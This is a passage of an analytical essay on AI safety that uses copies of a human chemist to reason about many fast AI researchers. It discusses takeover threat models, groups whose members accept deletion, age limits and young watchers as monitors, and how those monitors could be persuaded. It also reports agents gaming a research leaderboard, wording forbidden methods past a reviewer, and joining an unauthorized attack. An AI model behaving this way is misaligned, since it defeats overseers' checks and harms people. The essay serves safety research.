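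Selection on productivity could also make the group milder. If careful copies waste fewer experiments and the laboratory's measure of productivity reflects this, careful copies will become the majority. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, discuss Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources, like those of evolved animals. Whether copies of a person would develop such drives depends on who does the selecting. Farmers, for example, have bred cattle to be docile for thousands of years. A laboratory that made extra copies of researchers who report their mistakes would get more researchers who do so, or who are good at appearing to. Selfish drives are more likely if the copies have to compete for their next run, because a copy who badly wants to run again will compete harder.

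The laboratory can also make every new copy from the original scan so that changes don't build up. This loses whatever earlier copies learned, unless they wrote it down.

### Copies who accept deletion

Most workers would refuse a job if their employer planned to erase them afterwards. A copy might accept if she cared more about her group than about her own survival. In his 2010 paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves like this. He calls these groups superorganisms.

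A group of copied researchers who accept deletion can train one copy for a task, run a thousand copies of her, and delete them all when the task is done. If a member's loyalty fades, the group can replace her with an earlier saved version. A group whose members refuse deletion has to keep paying for hardware to run people it no longer needs, so it loses work to cheaper rivals.

A copy who doesn't mind being deleted has no selfish reason to resist being switched off, so she lacks one of the most worrying instrumental goals. But a researcher who cares about herself can stall when she gets a terrible order, or resign and talk to a newspaper. A group that selects its members for loyalty loses this protection. Its members may also resist anyone who tries to switch off the group, because the group is what they care about.

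Shulman argues that the greater abilities and closer coordination of superorganisms could raise the risk that they override human values, but could also make global coordination problems easier to solve. His argument is about evolutionary pressures in a society that doesn't exist yet, and laws could change those pressures. For example, if every copy had a right to keep running, a group would save much less money by having members who accept deletion.

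In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg conclude that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. More tentatively, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since this would make the initial population of emulations larger. On this view, it would be unusually dangerous to start with an emulated chemist who runs a thousand times faster from her first day.

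Eckersley and Sandberg also think a lot depends on computer security. If owners can enforce their rights to computing time, emulation looks comparatively safe, but if computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilize international politics. A laboratory can restart everyone from the original scan only on computers it controls, and the copies most willing to steal would multiply fastest on stolen ones.

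### Billions of copies at a hundred times speed

David Matolcsi is more optimistic about large societies of copies. In his 2025 post *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, he gives a counter-example to the central statement of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED). The statement is that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The book counts a mind as superintelligent if it far outdoes every human at predicting and steering nearly all kinds of events. Matolcsi's counter-example begins with emulations of his friends.

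1. Some of his friends are clever enough, and good enough at working in large teams, that billions of emulations of them at 100 times human speed would probably soon surpass humanity in economic, scientific and military ability.
2. Some of the same friends are decent enough that this collective would probably not kill everyone.
3. Techniques similar to current ones will probably be able to produce AI systems that are about as clever, cooperative and decent as these friends, at least under normal conditions and over a few years.
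4. Billions of these AI systems at 100 times human speed would be a superintelligence by the book's definition.
5. They would probably not kill everyone either.
6. So someone could build a superintelligence with such techniques without making everyone's death overwhelmingly likely.

The first premise relies on how much thinking the copies could do. Just one billion copies at that speed would live through 100 billion subjective years per calendar year, a hundred times as many as the chemist's copies. Matolcsi expects centuries of progress within years. Slow experiments and poor coordination could delay this, but the premise allows for some delay because he gives the collective up to a decade for its most impressive feats.

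The second premise seems plausible for people Matolcsi has chosen for their decency. In the online discussion about a billion copies of a random American, even a commenter who expected the copies to seize power gave only a 15 percent chance of an existential catastrophe. Matolcsi accepts that rule by one person's copies might be "suboptimal and undemocratic" for everyone else. A commenter on his post recalls that Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, has several times proposed uploading the smartest humans and running them for a thousand subjective years. If so, Yudkowsky may mostly accept the first two premises.

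Emulations are only a comparison in this argument, since nobody can make them with current techniques. Matolcsi considers the third premise, about AI systems, the most contentious. In its favour, he says that developers could safely study one such system at normal speed, because a single system as clever as his friends couldn't take over the world.

Matolcsi's argument also needs only a 10 percent chance that his counter-example works, because the book implies that the chance of everyone dying is over 90 percent. If the counter-example's three AI premises are independent, each needs a probability of just 46 percent, since 0.46³ is about 0.1. His argument could therefore refute the book's statement even if the collective had an 89 percent chance of killing everyone. One commenter found this too pedantic and compared it to answering a warning about nuclear war by pointing out that the missiles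 could all land in the ocean.

### Shutdown after twenty years

Matolcsi recommends several safeguards in case the collective's values drift or its society develops in unexpected ways. Every copy would shut down after twenty subjective years, and most of the population would have run for less than one year since being copied from the original person. A young copy would monitor each older one, and the copies would agree not to race each other.

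At a hundred times human speed, twenty subjective years take 73 days and one year takes less than four. Keeping most of the population in their first subjective year requires very high turnover. Suppose the laboratory starts copies at a steady rate, and a fraction f of them continue past their first year and run for the full twenty. For every copy in her first year, there are then 19f older ones. The young are a majority only if 19f is less than 1, so more than eighteen in every nineteen copies have to stop by the end of their first year.

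The safeguard therefore needs nearly everyone in the population to accept an early end, much as in Shulman's superorganisms. Someone must also choose which copies continue. The effects of this selection don't build up over generations, because each new copy is made from the original scan. But written rules, training material and the opinions of older copies do pass between generations, and they can change while the scan stays the same.

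The age limit considerably reduces drift in individuals. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance per subjective year of becoming willing to hurt people for a result, the hypothetical risk used earlier, it has only a 2 percent chance of changing in twenty years. Under Matolcsi's proposed age structure, about half a percent of the copies running at any moment would have changed. That is still five million in a population of a billion, but nearly all of their colleagues would object to what they wanted to do.

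Drift in the group as a whole depends on whether its members drift together. If r is the correlation between the drifts of any two of N copies, then

typical drift of the group's average = typical drift of one copy × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

When a million copies drift independently, their average drifts a thousandth as far as a single copy does. If the correlation between any two copies' drift is 0.25, the average drifts half as far as a single copy, and adding more copies makes almost no difference. Copies who start from the same scan and read the same messages could easily drift together. Having recently started copies watch the older ones would help, because the new copies haven't had time to drift, provided that the older ones don't persuade them.

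### What the watchers might miss

Commenters on Matolcsi's post doubted that the watchers would resist persuasion. One argued that a huge population of humanlike minds would be so unfamiliar that ideas spreading inside it could have extreme effects, even if every mind began as a friendly one. Another pointed out that AI language models left talking to each other for a long time soon start discussing spirals, candles and the void.

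Matolcsi replied that those conversations have no structure or purpose. He suggested an experiment in which fresh models keep joining, read only the last few messages and check whether the others are going off topic, perhaps with the right to replace them. He thought this would keep the conversation fairly normal but probably not very productive. He was also quite confident that an army of his own emulations wouldn't kill everyone, especially with reasonable precautions.

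In a further reply, a commenter pointed out a weakness in the experiment. Text that can win over one newcomer can probably win over the next, so a steady supply of newcomers may favour the ideas that best persuade newcomers. The commenter added that fresh copies may come to agree with the old ones once they have seen the same things. The chemist's copies would have the same difficulty. A young watcher who reads only a few messages can't tell whether a ten-year research plan is sound, and if an older copy explains it to her, that copy has a chance to persuade her.

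Another commenter thought Matolcsi's phrase "suboptimal and undemocratic" understated the danger. Identical minds share blind spots and biases, so even a perfectly well-meaning person's copies could bring about a catastrophe without noticing. Someone asked whether the copies of a person who took this danger seriously could avoid it by seeking out other people's views, but the commenter didn't think anyone could. The collective could instead include copies of several people with different blind spots. They would be better able to catch each other's mistakes, but they would also have more to disagree about.

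The most detailed objection is based on disagreement. Its author accepts all of Matolcsi's steps but still expects disaster, predicting that the collective will split into warring parties, with humans as collateral damage. This could happen in three ways. Outsiders with incompatible political goals might exploit disagreements inside the collective or seize part of it. Members who want more offspring or resources might get them and redesign their successors, producing in a few generations changes that would take natural evolution millions of years. A large organization can also go wrong in ways that no single member can fix or even recognize.

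The same commenter accepts that frequent restarts could prevent the second and third problems, but argues that a rival whose copies run without restarts would then win any conflict. This objection is serious if there are rivals, but matters much less if the collective is far ahead of everyone else. Two other commenters are more hopeful. One suggests that early AI systems would worry about drift themselves and might coordinate better than humans to limit it. The other thinks that opposing superintelligences could use a lottery to decide who gets a disputed piece of land instead of destroying it.

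The hardest danger to remove seems to be that the collective builds something worse than itself. Steve Byrnes commented that a civilization of human-level systems might create a much more powerful and badly misaligned superintelligence, "just as actual humans seem likely to do right now". Age limits don't prevent this, because researchers could build it without having drifted. Another commenter feared that billions of very clever, very fast people would bring the disaster in months rather than years.

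Rules against building such a machine might work better among copies than among people today, because the copies have similar values, can watch each other's computers and have already agreed not to race. But one group that broke the rules would be enough for the machine to be built.

Matolcsi conceded much of this in his reply to Byrnes. He said he didn't know whether a stable collective of human-level AI systems that spares humanity is possible even in principle, and that even if it is, the first attempt might end in disaster. He called relying on one "a deeply irresponsible plan" with a worryingly high chance of extinction or other very bad outcomes, though he still didn't think it was more than 90 percent likely to fail. He also doubted that people would wait years for billions of carefully governed copies to produce results when they could try to build faster and smarter minds instead.

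## What carries over to AI systems that imitate human researchers

Nobody can yet scan the chemist's brain, but a company could train an AI system on everything she has written and ask it to continue her work. A scan would preserve whatever makes her act as she does, including causes nobody has identified. Training instead adjusts a different system until its outputs roughly match hers in the available examples. This process doesn't depend on why the outputs match, so the system may share her habits but not her reasons for them.

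Even a model that closely matches the chemist could make many decisions that she wouldn't. Suppose it makes the same choice as her in a million test cases. We can be 95 percent confident that it departs from her in fewer than about three in a million cases of the same kind. But a million copies of the model, running at a thousand times her speed and making one important decision per subjective day, would make 365 billion decisions per calendar year. At a rate of three in a million, about 1.1 million of these would be decisions that she wouldn't have made. The tests also cover only familiar kinds of cases, and her records don't show how she would behave as one of a million copies.

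Current AI assistants are further from the chemist than this, because they are first trained to imitate a huge number of people. Anthropic compares a model at this stage to an author who must understand the psychology of many characters. In one of its examples, a man called David protects his own ambitions by giving a friend a lukewarm reference. To continue such stories well, a model needs some representation of David's motives as well as those of kinder people. Anthropic calls these characters personas, and further training makes the model play a helpful one. If we concluded that the chemist would remain a mild optimizer, that conclusion would therefore apply to a character the model can play, and we would still need to know whether the model keeps playing her when the work becomes unusual.

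The unfavourable results carry over more easily than the reassuring ones because they don't depend on the worker being human, as most of the reassuring ones do. A manager who takes the best of a million drafts applies about 20 bits of selection whether a person or a model wrote them, and day-long reviews delay a fast model as much as a fast chemist.

### Learning to pursue goals before learning to refuse

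In late 2022, Nate Soares and Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, discussed whether training could produce a safe imitation of a researcher. Karnofsky summarized the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and Soares reviewed the summary.

They agreed that to be dangerous, an AI has to be powerful enough to overcome humanity, pursue instrumental goals, and lack a reliable habit of avoiding obviously dangerous or unintended acts, such as releasing a bioweapon. Karnofsky then chose a training method that he considered among the safer ones. Developers make a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and train it to predict text until it can do the work of the best alignment researchers. They then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns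 a reward, to make it act exactly like one particular researcher, whom the summary calls Alice.

Both men accept that a fully faithful imitation of Alice should be safe. She has some instrumental goals, as anyone who gets things done must, but she is very good at avoiding obviously dangerous acts. They disagree about whether training would produce such an imitation before the model became dangerous.

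Soares's first premise is that a model can't do important new research without picking up instrumental goals. Early in training it learns simple facts about Alice, the researcher it imitates, such as her favourite colour, or that after examining one artificial neuron she examines another. These patterns stop helping once she has decoded every neuron in a network and has to work out how they fit together. General habits help in unfamiliar situations, such as gaining a broader understanding, keeping options open and removing obstacles. A model without these habits would work aimlessly, perhaps decoding the first neuron again. Good researchers also keep asking themselves what they are really trying to achieve, and Soares thinks a model that does this could end up with different aims.

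His second premise is that avoiding dangerous acts takes much more training to learn than these habits do. The training data are full of people pursuing goals, but contain far fewer examples of people turning down a real chance to do something terrible. Alice's good behaviour also has many possible explanations. She doesn't murder strangers for their money, but neither would someone who secretly planned to conquer the world, because it wouldn't be an effective first step. Slightly wrong scruples are also harder to notice, because a model can succeed despite them, whereas a model that is bad at removing obstacles gets stuck.

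A calculation shows how the second premise could be true. Suppose two explanations of Alice start out equally likely: she is decent, or she behaves well only when someone might catch her. If both predict the same behaviour in a million ordinary situations, observing those situations leaves the odds even. Suppose she also had ten chances to gain by hurting someone unnoticed, and the second explanation gives a 50% chance that she would do so each time. If she refused all ten times, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1 in favour of decency. A few revealing examples are therefore better evidence than any number of ordinary ones, but few people leave a written record of such moments, and almost nobody has had the chance to refuse control of the world.

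Soares was about 85 percent confident in his view. Since the danger requires both premises, each must have a probability of at least 85 percent, or about 92 percent if they are independent and equally likely. His confidence came from playing both sides of an imaginary game. One player describes a way the trained model might go wrong, the other names an example in the training data that would have corrected the error, and they continue until someone has to say something far-fetched. Each man expected his own side to win, so the game mostly reproduces their disagreement, and Soares granted that the players would find it hard to agree on whose claims were more far-fetched.

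Karnofsky hadn't considered the danger before and found it plausible, but he thought it much less likely than Soares did. In his view, the model only has to avoid egregiously awful acts, and a realistic amount of training might achieve that. He also thought that a system could do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many other ways and hardly reflecting on its aims, so it might never reach the strange situations in which its scruples would fail. He guessed that someone who had studied the question in more detail might reasonably reach about 70 percent confidence in Soares's view.

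A later reviewer of the exchange thought Karnofsky was relying on the imitation being imperfect. Alice has never built machines to take over the world, but there may be circumstances in which she would think it right to do so, and a good enough imitation of her would then do it too. The reviewer added that plenty of people would abuse unlimited power, so even a perfect imitation wouldn't guarantee safety. On this view, it isn't clear that any imitation can be accurate enough to be useful while still being inaccurate enough to be safe.

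### Asking for a post from 2050

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, describes a problem that gets worse as a model gets better at predicting people. The model is useful only if it produces research that doesn't exist yet, so a user might ask it for a johnswentworth post from 2050. To answer well, the model has to estimate who will be writing under that name then. If a superhuman AI will probably have taken over by 2050, the best prediction may be a text in which that AI poses as Wentworth and tries to influence the reader in ways that help the takeover.

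An emulation doesn't have this problem, because it continues from the moment of the scan in whatever quiet surroundings its hosts provide. A model given the prompt instead has to predict how the real world goes on.

Suppose that without a takeover Wentworth certainly writes the post, and that after a takeover there is a one in ten chance that an AI writes it in his name. If the model puts the chance of a takeover by the requested date at p, the chance that the predicted post is by an AI is

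0.1p / (0.1p + 1 − p)

A future with probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits to pick out, just as choosing the best of N drafts takes log₂ N.

| Chance of no takeover by the requested date | Bits needed to pick out such a future | Chance that the post is by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 9% |
| 1 in 32 | 5 | 76% |
| 1 in a million | 20 | over 99.99% |

Wentworth concludes that imitating humans can supply only a limited number of bits of optimization, so it helps mainly when we are already close to solving the problem. Engineers might try to change the model's beliefs about the world so that it assumes no AI takeover. But if the model gives avoiding takeover a one-in-a-million chance, the futures that remain are bizarre. In some of them an asteroid or a nuclear war has ended AI research, and hardly any contain a researcher working peacefully for decades.

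One reply in the comments is to keep the date fixed. The imitated researcher wakes up on the same morning in every run, with no memory of the earlier runs but with notes on all the work he did in them. The model's predictions then have to account only for takeovers that might happen within that short period, and they can occasionally be checked against the real researcher. This makes the problem milder, but the remaining risk can add up, and if one run contained an AI's writing, the researcher would read the notes from it in every later run. If each run has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of containing such writing, the chance of at least one such run is 9.5 percent over 10,000 daily runs, or about 27 years of work.

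Another commenter objected to treating unlikely conditions as a sign of strong optimization. If rain and sun are equally likely each day, any particular weather record for the next twenty days has a probability of about one in a million without being extreme. A user could choose weather that keeps certain voters at home, so that politicians who favour strict AI regulation win close elections. The commenter admitted that such a pattern might be suspicious enough for the model to predict a world in which an AI controls the weather.

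The objection is right about the counting, since an arbitrary weather record doesn't score high on anything. But a user who wants a safe future chooses the weather for its effect on AI, so the condition has to lower the probability of a hostile AI faster than it lowers the probability of the whole world. Wentworth still called imitation the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". If a very powerful model arrived next month, he would start by asking it for posts from the near future and read each one before asking for more.

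### An optimizer built on an imitation

Michael Cohen made a more cautious proposal in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). A group of happy, cooperative people lives in a house with a computer, and a model learns to predict what they type in response to what appears on the screen. Once it predicts them well enough, the developers stop training it and run many fast copies, which might be able to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. Cohen expected the model to contain an optimizer, since people are optimizers, but he hoped it would be a mild one like them, which he described as "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive".

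A commenter worried that the model might learn to plan better than any human, since superhuman planning is probably simpler to describe than human planning. Cohen replied that the data would immediately rule out the people in the house being powerful planners with dangerous goals, since such planners would have taken over the world and these people hadn't. The commenter called this a very good argument, but raised a version of Soares's worry about the order of learning. A neural network might suddenly discover how to plan in general and learn only later how people limit their plans, so for a while it would plan without those limits. Another objection was that an imitation accurate enough to be safe would need more data and computing power than a dangerous AI, so the dangerous AI would come first. Cohen doubted this, because an AI trying to take over would also need a good model of how people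 think strategically.

His reply about powerful planners doesn't cover planners who wait for an opportunity, and his later work shows why this matters. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that tries to earn as much reward as possible while staying close to an imitation of trusted people. Developers of language models use this method to stop a system from exploiting mistakes in the reward. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also measures how far best-of-N selection moves the winner from an ordinary draft.

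The difficulty is that an imitator can't rule out descriptions of the chemist that fit her records but predict different behavior later. One description is that she always behaves as she does in her records. Another is that she does so until 2031 and then does whatever earns the most reward. Her records from before 2031 fit both equally well. An ideal imitator gives less weight to longer descriptions, so if the second is Δ bits longer, its weight is 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. However small this weight is, a system that seeks reward can behave as the second description predicts, and the switch adds at most about Δ bits of divergence in total.

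Cohen and colleagues prove this for any event E that has never happened before and any measure of reward U. After E, there is a way of acting that earns nearly the maximum reward and whose divergence from the imitator is at most roughly

K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d

K stands for the length of the shortest computer program that specifies something, c is a number that the search for this way of acting takes as an input, and d is a small constant. If U and E are simple, the sum can be modest. It doesn't depend on how decent the trusted people are, and it doesn't include the amount of training data. The amount of data matters only because simple events that have never happened become scarcer as records grow. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly, and they compare it to the trouble that developers of self-driving cars have with road conditions missing from their enormous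 datasets.

No computer can run the ideal imitator in this proof, so the paper also tests the idea on a language model, Mixtral. One copy of the model played a student. Another played a teacher and was trained with rewards for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral over the conversation was limited. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward every time.

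With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently, but it still used most of its allowance to become silent. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly meets remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. In automated comparisons, a judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time. Silence is a harmless failure, and the teacher didn't reach it by the kind of powerful search the theorem assumes. The experiment does support the claim that a reward can lead an imitation into simple behaviour that the humans it imitates would hardly ever show.

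Cohen and colleagues suggest a more pessimistic imitator. It considers every description of the trusted person that is still reasonably likely and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If three descriptions of the chemist remain after she has found her nitrogen-fixing soil bacterium, the imitator gives each action the lowest of its three probabilities.

| What she does next | First description | Second description | Third description | Pessimistic imitator |
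|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the bacterium | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Orders another test | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Waits | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Asks a human for help | | | | 0.3 |

The imitator's lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, so it asks for help with probability 0.3. In the right setup, the descriptions it considers include the true one with high probability. If they do, it never does anything that the chemist would certainly not do. Its requests for help become rarer over time, but a very fast imitator would face the same long waits for human answers as the chemist. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues expect it to be only decently superhuman, because staying close to human behaviour limits what it can achieve.

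### What a country of geniuses might want

Companies that build AI assistants don't try to reproduce one trusted person, so their systems' goals are uncertain. Amodei lists five dangers from his "country of geniuses". The country might have hostile aims. If it is obedient, terrorists could use its members as mercenaries, or a dictator or a company could use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment, and the speed of change could destabilize the world in less direct ways. Replacing the geniuses with copies of the chemist would reduce the danger of hostile aims. It would also help prevent both kinds of misuse if the copies could refuse orders. It would do little to prevent unemployment or instability, since decent researchers can put people out of work just as quickly.

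On the first danger, Amodei rejects the idea that a powerful AI must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He thinks models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives, or personas, from the text they learn to predict, and that later training mostly selects among these personas instead of creating a goal from nothing. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that the model needn't work out its methods purely from the desired result. Such a model would be close to a mild optimizer, like a chemist who has learned how to do research properly and doesn't consider robbing a bank to pay for it.

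Amodei still expects some models to behave in focused, persistent and destructive ways. They might imitate science fiction, reach terrible moral conclusions, or acquire a persona that seeks power. He also doubts that well-behaved AI systems can be relied on to restrain the others, since companies use similar training methods and most systems may descend from very few base models. Copies of the chemist couldn't be relied on to restrain one another either, because they all start out as the same person.

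Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accepts that current models are psychologically complex but expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it" and act optimally, because he sees complexity as a way of coping with limitations. He says the same happens to people who become advanced enough in a narrow field. He also argues that an AI with many goals would still have reason to seek power, because power is useful for a hundred goals as well as for one. AI systems need not share the limits that help human societies keep some balance of power, such as the fact that each person can be in only one place, has limited abilities, grows old and dies.

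Mowshowitz applies the second premise of the argument about the chemist, that mildness depends on limits, to AI. His point about expertise supports the premise less than he suggests, because getting better at a task is different from coming to care only about its result. A chess grandmaster plays closer to the best possible moves than a beginner, but her skill doesn't make her more willing to drug her opponent. His point about the balance of power is stronger, because it would hold even if every AI had the motives of an ordinary person.

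### Groups of agents that do alignment research

By 2026, companies were using large groups of AI agents to do research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents' job was to find training methods that reduce one of ten known faults in smaller models, such as deception, flattering agreement with the user, or revealing private information.

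Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The score combined three to five tests and was zero if the model failed to improve on any of them. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

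The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

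The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the best score would exceed the true value by more than two and a half standard deviations of noise. The agents also tried similar approaches. The same basic technique was behind 98 percent of their methods for reducing flattering agreement, much as copies of the chemist would keep returning to her favourite methods.

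A second monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping that random variation would give it a higher score. In others, agents built training data to resemble the tests, or worded their description of a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. An agent that repeats a measurement to get a better number, rather than to find out what is true as the chemist does, is already optimizing the score instead of the science. The true rate of cheating may be higher than 2.4 percent, since the monitor could have missed some cases.

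The success of Chen's agents is at most weak evidence against Soares in his dispute with Karnofsky. Karnofsky had said that Soares should change his mind if AI systems became the main contributors to fairly impressive alignment papers while still seeming silly in other ways and without causing a catastrophe. But Karnofsky wanted research that went beyond the existing frontier and truly grappled with the problem. Chen's agents had a score to improve and could get feedback within the hour, whereas Soares's first premise concerns research in which nobody can say in advance what the next step should be.

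Errors are also harder to catch in research that has no clear measure of success. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could produce a convincing but mistaken case that the next AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive. A million honest copies of the chemist could make the same mistake, particularly if someone kept whichever safety argument sounded best.

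### Why agents trained on results are a poor test

Other agents have behaved much worse. METR reported in August 2026 that many AI agents under test had joined an unauthorized attack, which no decent researcher would do. Although these agents were a large group of fast workers with a task to complete, their behavior doesn't settle the question about the chemist, because they differed from her in more than speed and numbers, above all in their training.

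Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement on outcomes, which strengthens whatever led to a high score. Karnofsky and Soares disagree about pure imitation, but they agree that it is dangerous to use this kind of training to push AI systems to do ambitious things that humans can't. Such training strengthens instrumental goals, because resources and persistence help with almost any task. It also teaches a system to avoid acts that its overseers would notice and punish, which looks the same as avoiding harmful acts until the overseers can no longer catch the system.

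People learn from rewards too, and a chemist whose grants depend on striking results may start to cut corners. But she formed friendships, made promises and developed a conscience before she had a grant, and the thought experiment only speeds her up or copies her, without training her to care more about results. When AI agents trained on outcomes misbehave in a large group, we can't tell whether the size of the group caused it or the training had already given each agent the wrong priorities. Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret, because developers also train agents to be harmless and monitors block many of their mistakes.

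The gap between these agents and imitations of people may be widening. Karnofsky imagined a method that used about ten episodes of reinforcement learning. The reader who later reviewed the exchange thought this small amount looked less realistic after the success of reasoning models, which are trained with much more. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether models will remain like personas as developers use more reinforcement learning. A commenter considered this question especially important because, in the scenario *AI 2027*, reinforcement learning eventually uses more computing power than training to predict text.

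A fairer experiment would start with a model trained only to predict careful researchers. Experimenters could vary how many copies run, how long they run and how strictly someone selects among their results, then repeat everything with the same model after training it on outcomes. If misconduct per copy rose with the number of copies in both versions, running more copies would be dangerous in itself, and the chemist's copies would have more reason to worry. If it rose only in the version trained on outcomes, that training would be the more likely cause.
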